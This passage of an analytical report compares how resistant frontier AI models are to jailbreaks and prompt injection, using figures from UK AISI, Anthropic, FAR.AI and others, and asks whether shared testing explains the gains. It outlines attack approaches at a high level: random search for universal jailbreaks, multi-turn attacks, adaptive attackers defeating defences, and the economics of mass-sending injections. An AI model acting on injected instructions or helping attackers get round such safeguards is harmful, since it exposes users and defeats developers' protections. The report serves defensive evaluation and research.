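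| UK AISI | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse | Two leading systems, six months apart | 10 minutes, then over 7 hours |
| Anthropic | Chance that a stored prompt injection succeeds within 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8, then Opus 5 | 5.5%, then 2.0% |
| Anthropic | The same | GPT-5.5, then GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.8%, then 20.0% |
| Anthropic | Successful injections per attempt, writing code | Claude Opus 4.8, then Opus 5 | 7.03%, then 0.56% |
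| Anthropic | Successful injections per attempt, operating a computer screen | Claude Opus 4.8, then Opus 5 | 7.14%, then 0.54% |
| Anthropic | Successful injections per attempt, using a browser | Claude Opus 4.8, then Opus 5 | 31.5%, then 3.70% |
| Timm and colleagues | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search, July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Timm and colleagues | The same | Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 |
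| Timm and colleagues | The same | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; over $14,000 if one exists |

The tests on a computer screen go back furthest. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that the attacker beat 78.6% of the scenarios within 200 attempts. That percentage matches 11 of 14 scenarios, so Anthropic probably used 14, as it did in its later tests. In those, the attacker beat seven scenarios against Opus 4.8 and one against Opus 5.

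The improvement was not steady across Anthropic's models. In the browser test, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5 but 0.93% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5. Safeguards outside the model made a larger difference than the choice of model. With Anthropic's strongest set on, the success rate against Opus 4.8 fell from 31.5% to 0.08%, and no attack worked on the other three models.

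The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers that last result, but its headline is too optimistic. If an attacker fails in all 129 test scenarios, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%, and that bound applies only to scenarios and attacks like the ones Anthropic chose.

The results also call for caution because Anthropic ran these tests on its own products. In the coding test, the automated attacker had practised on earlier models, so a new model may have done well partly because the attacks were out of date. Anthropic has also changed its benchmarks, dropping an older one from the security company Gray Swan because Claude models were getting nearly perfect scores. In late 2025, an attacker making ten attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark had a 33.6% chance of success, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus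 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. That figure is not directly comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5.

Less comparable data is available for OpenAI and Google. VentureBeat says other developers' system cards, unlike Anthropic's, don't report prompt injection results separately for coding, browsing and other uses. In Anthropic's test of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol was barely better than its predecessor, and two other versions of GPT-5.6 did worse, at 30.4% and 43.9%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro can't be ranked fairly on that test because Gray Swan collected the attacks in a competition where people attacked Gemini directly.

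### Developers, kinds of misuse and open models

Jailbreak success varied widely between models in FAR.AI's tests in the summer of 2026. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of techniques and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had chosen. Of the random combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the red-teamer's combinations, 385 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini. No combination worked universally on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

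None of the 1,000 randomly chosen combinations worked, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. With more than 100 million possible combinations, as many as 300,000 could work. The automated graders also missed about 24% of the real jailbreaks in a hand-checked sample, so the counts for all the models may be somewhat low.

A newer model isn't always harder to attack. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four fields. Random search found more universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 than in Grok 4.3 overall.

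UK AISI has seen similar differences. In *State of Jailbreaks*, one of its researchers says that some developers' latest models take about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others' take about five hours. UK AISI also finds it much easier to get forbidden answers outside biology. Some monitoring models check for only one kind of misuse, and a company can block a subject more strictly if few people have an innocent reason to ask about it. A company that advertises its robustness to biological misuse may therefore have done little about fraud.

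Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to protect because a user can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off any filters. UK AISI could attack them about as quickly as the worst-defended closed models. It estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in ability, so a criminal who can't get past a closed model's safeguards may only have to wait for an open model to catch up. The delay still has some value if governments and companies use it to prepare.

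The security company F5 (2026) reported in August that open models were catching up in ability but not in security. Its monthly index ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last for security. F5 has a commercial interest in the subject, but its ranking matches FAR.AI's in first and last place.

### What one figure means for an attacker

A single stored prompt injection succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time in Anthropic's test. Suppose that each attempt also has a 5% chance of getting the sender blocked, which is an invented figure. The formula for repeated attempts, S = p / (p + d − pd), gives:

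S = 0.031 / (0.031 + 0.05 − 0.00155) = 39%

The attacker therefore has about a 39% chance of succeeding before someone blocks him. Against Claude Opus 5, where a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, the chance would be about 4%.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same odds, and the measurements contradict this. At a constant 3.1% per attempt, an attacker would have a 38% chance of succeeding against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts, but the measured figure was 20.0%. The gap is larger over longer runs. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with 100, where constant odds would predict 99%. Some targets are probably easy and others nearly impossible, so an attacker who has failed many times is probably facing a difficult one, and the formula overstates the chance that the next attempt will succeed.

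A scammer can get around this by trying each target once. If he sent one message to 1,000 assistants, he could expect 31 successes at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate and two at Opus 5's. At $10,000 per success, the two successes against Opus 5 would bring in $20,000, and sending 1,000 emails costs very little. So the attack may stay profitable even after a large improvement in the model, unless the scammer also risks punishment.

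Real attacks probably succeed less often, because Gray Swan chose 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models, and a scammer usually doesn't know how the victim's assistant works.

### Attackers who adapt

Many defences do well against a fixed set of attacks but fail against an attacker who adapts to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested two defences that add instructions or markers to help a model distinguish its user's request from outside text. The attack success rate was as low as 1% on a standard set of attacks, but above 95% for both defences against an automated attacker that adapted to them. Human participants also beat one defence 265 times and the other 178 times.

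*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the same work defeated 12 defences in all, and cites another study that got past all eight of the defences it tested. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that attackers who know how a jailbreak detector works can reduce the share of attacks it catches to nearly zero. These detectors can also raise false alarms on harmless prompts that look malicious.

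Even a longer conversation can change the result. The technology company Cisco tested 15 closed models with single messages and then with attacks that continued over several turns. The attacks' success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. For Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Grok 4.1 Fast, it rose by more than 54 percentage points. But three Amazon models resisted attacks better in the longer conversations, so a tester can't add a standard correction to single-message results. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast coincided with a fall of about 45 percentage points in the success rate, so a customer's choice of setting can matter as much as the choice of model.

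These findings are a strong reason to distrust any benchmark of stored attacks, including the one on which Opus 5 scored 2.0%. They are weaker evidence against UK AISI's result, because its experts could change their approach as they worked and still needed over seven hours. The academic attackers also often had advantages that a criminal lacks, such as full knowledge of the defence, and they didn't risk account bans. Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues as a reason for its own adaptive tests, where Opus 5 also did much better than Opus 4.8.

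### Cheaper attacks

Expert hours are a less useful measure of difficulty when attacks can be automated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of a universal jailbreak for hacking at $24 with Grok 4.5. Some of the techniques came from public forums and code repositories. An attacker who can run an automated search for jailbreaks needs much less skill than UK AISI's experts.

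The estimate of over $14,000 for the strongest models also applies only to random search. Timm and colleagues left out methods that learn from a model's replies, because running them against every model and request would have cost too much. Such methods can work better on well-defended models, and one of them might be cheaper than random search for an attacker with a single target.

The cost of automated attacks on targets other than AI systems has fallen quickly. In UK AISI's Zero Energy test, the median break-in cost about 60% less with GPT-6.2 Astra than with GPT-6 Astra. Judging by the running times that Help Net Security reports, both models cost about $10 or $11 an hour, so nearly all of the saving came from the newer model finishing sooner.

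If a model could find jailbreaks at that hourly cost, it could take ten times as long as Anthropic's successful challengers and still cost about $5,500, compared with $26,000 for the human experts. This is only an illustration, because breaking into a network is a different task from jailbreaking a model, but it shows how the expert hours needed for a jailbreak could keep rising while the attacker's costs fall. Developers can also use cheap automated attackers, as OpenAI does to train its browser agent.

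### Whether shared work is the reason

At least three things could explain why the best-defended models have become harder to attack. The models themselves may have improved, each company may have spent more on its own safeguards, or companies may have learned from governments, researchers and one another.

Better models are probably not the main reason. UK AISI found that ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack, and the Gray Swan competition also showed little connection between the two. General ability also can't explain why the same model can be hard to misuse for biology but easy to misuse for something else.

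Spending has more support as an explanation for why some systems are harder to attack. UK AISI says the differences between systems usually come from how much effort and money companies put into their defences. FAR.AI credits the strongest safeguards in its tests to more than a year of steady investment. Neither separates what a company learned by itself from what others taught it. Collaboration may also cause the spending, as when a company spends more because an outside tester has embarrassed it.

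OpenAI says its work with CAISI and UK AISI produced security improvements. OpenAI was also running its own tests, so it is unclear how much the institutes contributed to the overall trend.

FAR.AI's ranking is roughly what one would expect if government testing helped. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models held up, had agreements with CAISI from August 2024. Google and xAI, whose models failed, joined only in May 2026, two months before the final tests. But if the ranking of the four companies were random, the two early partners would still take the top two places one time in six. Anthropic and OpenAI may also have invited testers in because they already cared more about safeguards. UK AISI had also worked on safeguards with several leading companies, possibly including Google, so CAISI agreements may not fully show which companies had government help.

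The prompt injection results fit the theory less well. Claude Opus 5 was ten times as resistant as GPT-5.6 Sol over 15 attempts, although both developers had worked with the same two institutes. Meta wasn't among the five companies in CAISI's 2024 and 2026 agreements, yet its Muse Spark model did slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, at 16.5%. The 30-fold difference between two Claude models in the browser test must also have a cause other than Anthropic's choice of partners.

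Events in 2026 made a better comparison possible. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to a letter from its director that Kelly quotes, but reportedly didn't get early access to GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna or Claude Opus 5.5. Researchers could run the same new attacks on all four models. However, the untested models probably inherited safeguards that UK AISI had helped to improve, so even identical results wouldn't show that its testing was useless.

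Microsoft may offer a clearer test of a partnership's effect. In May 2026, it announced a partnership with UK AISI that includes safeguard testing. If UK AISI measured Microsoft's safeguards at the start and again a year later, it could compare the change with the change at a similar company without such a partner. With only one company in each group, though, any difference might have another cause.

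Another approach is to compare companies that received a warning with companies that did not. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI says it told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that their models would try to persuade people on harmful topics such as radicalisation. Later models from all three made such attempts far less often, with drops of more than 50 percentage points in some cases. This is encouraging, but all three companies had been warned, so the result can't show what they would have done otherwise.

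The best test would probably randomise attacks rather than companies. An organiser could collect 200 attacks that work on a developer's model, send the developer 100 of them chosen at random, and try all 200 on its next model. Suppose the success rate fell from 20% to 5% for the attacks the developer had seen and to 12% for the others. The developer would have achieved at least part of the eight-point fall for the others without the reports. The extra seven-point fall for the attacks it had seen would be the benefit of receiving a particular attack. Seven points would be a minimum estimate of the reports' benefit, because a good repair should also stop some unseen attacks.

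Nobody seems to have published a test that randomly chooses which attacks to share with developers and which to withhold, then replays both sets on newer models. Gray Swan's 2025 competition came close, because it withheld from each developer the attacks on competitors' closed models. Gray Swan could replay the shared and withheld attacks on newer models, but random assignment would be better because attacks that succeed against Claude may differ in other ways from those that succeed against Gemini. Organisers could limit the test to attacks with minor consequences and give developers the withheld attacks as soon as it ended.
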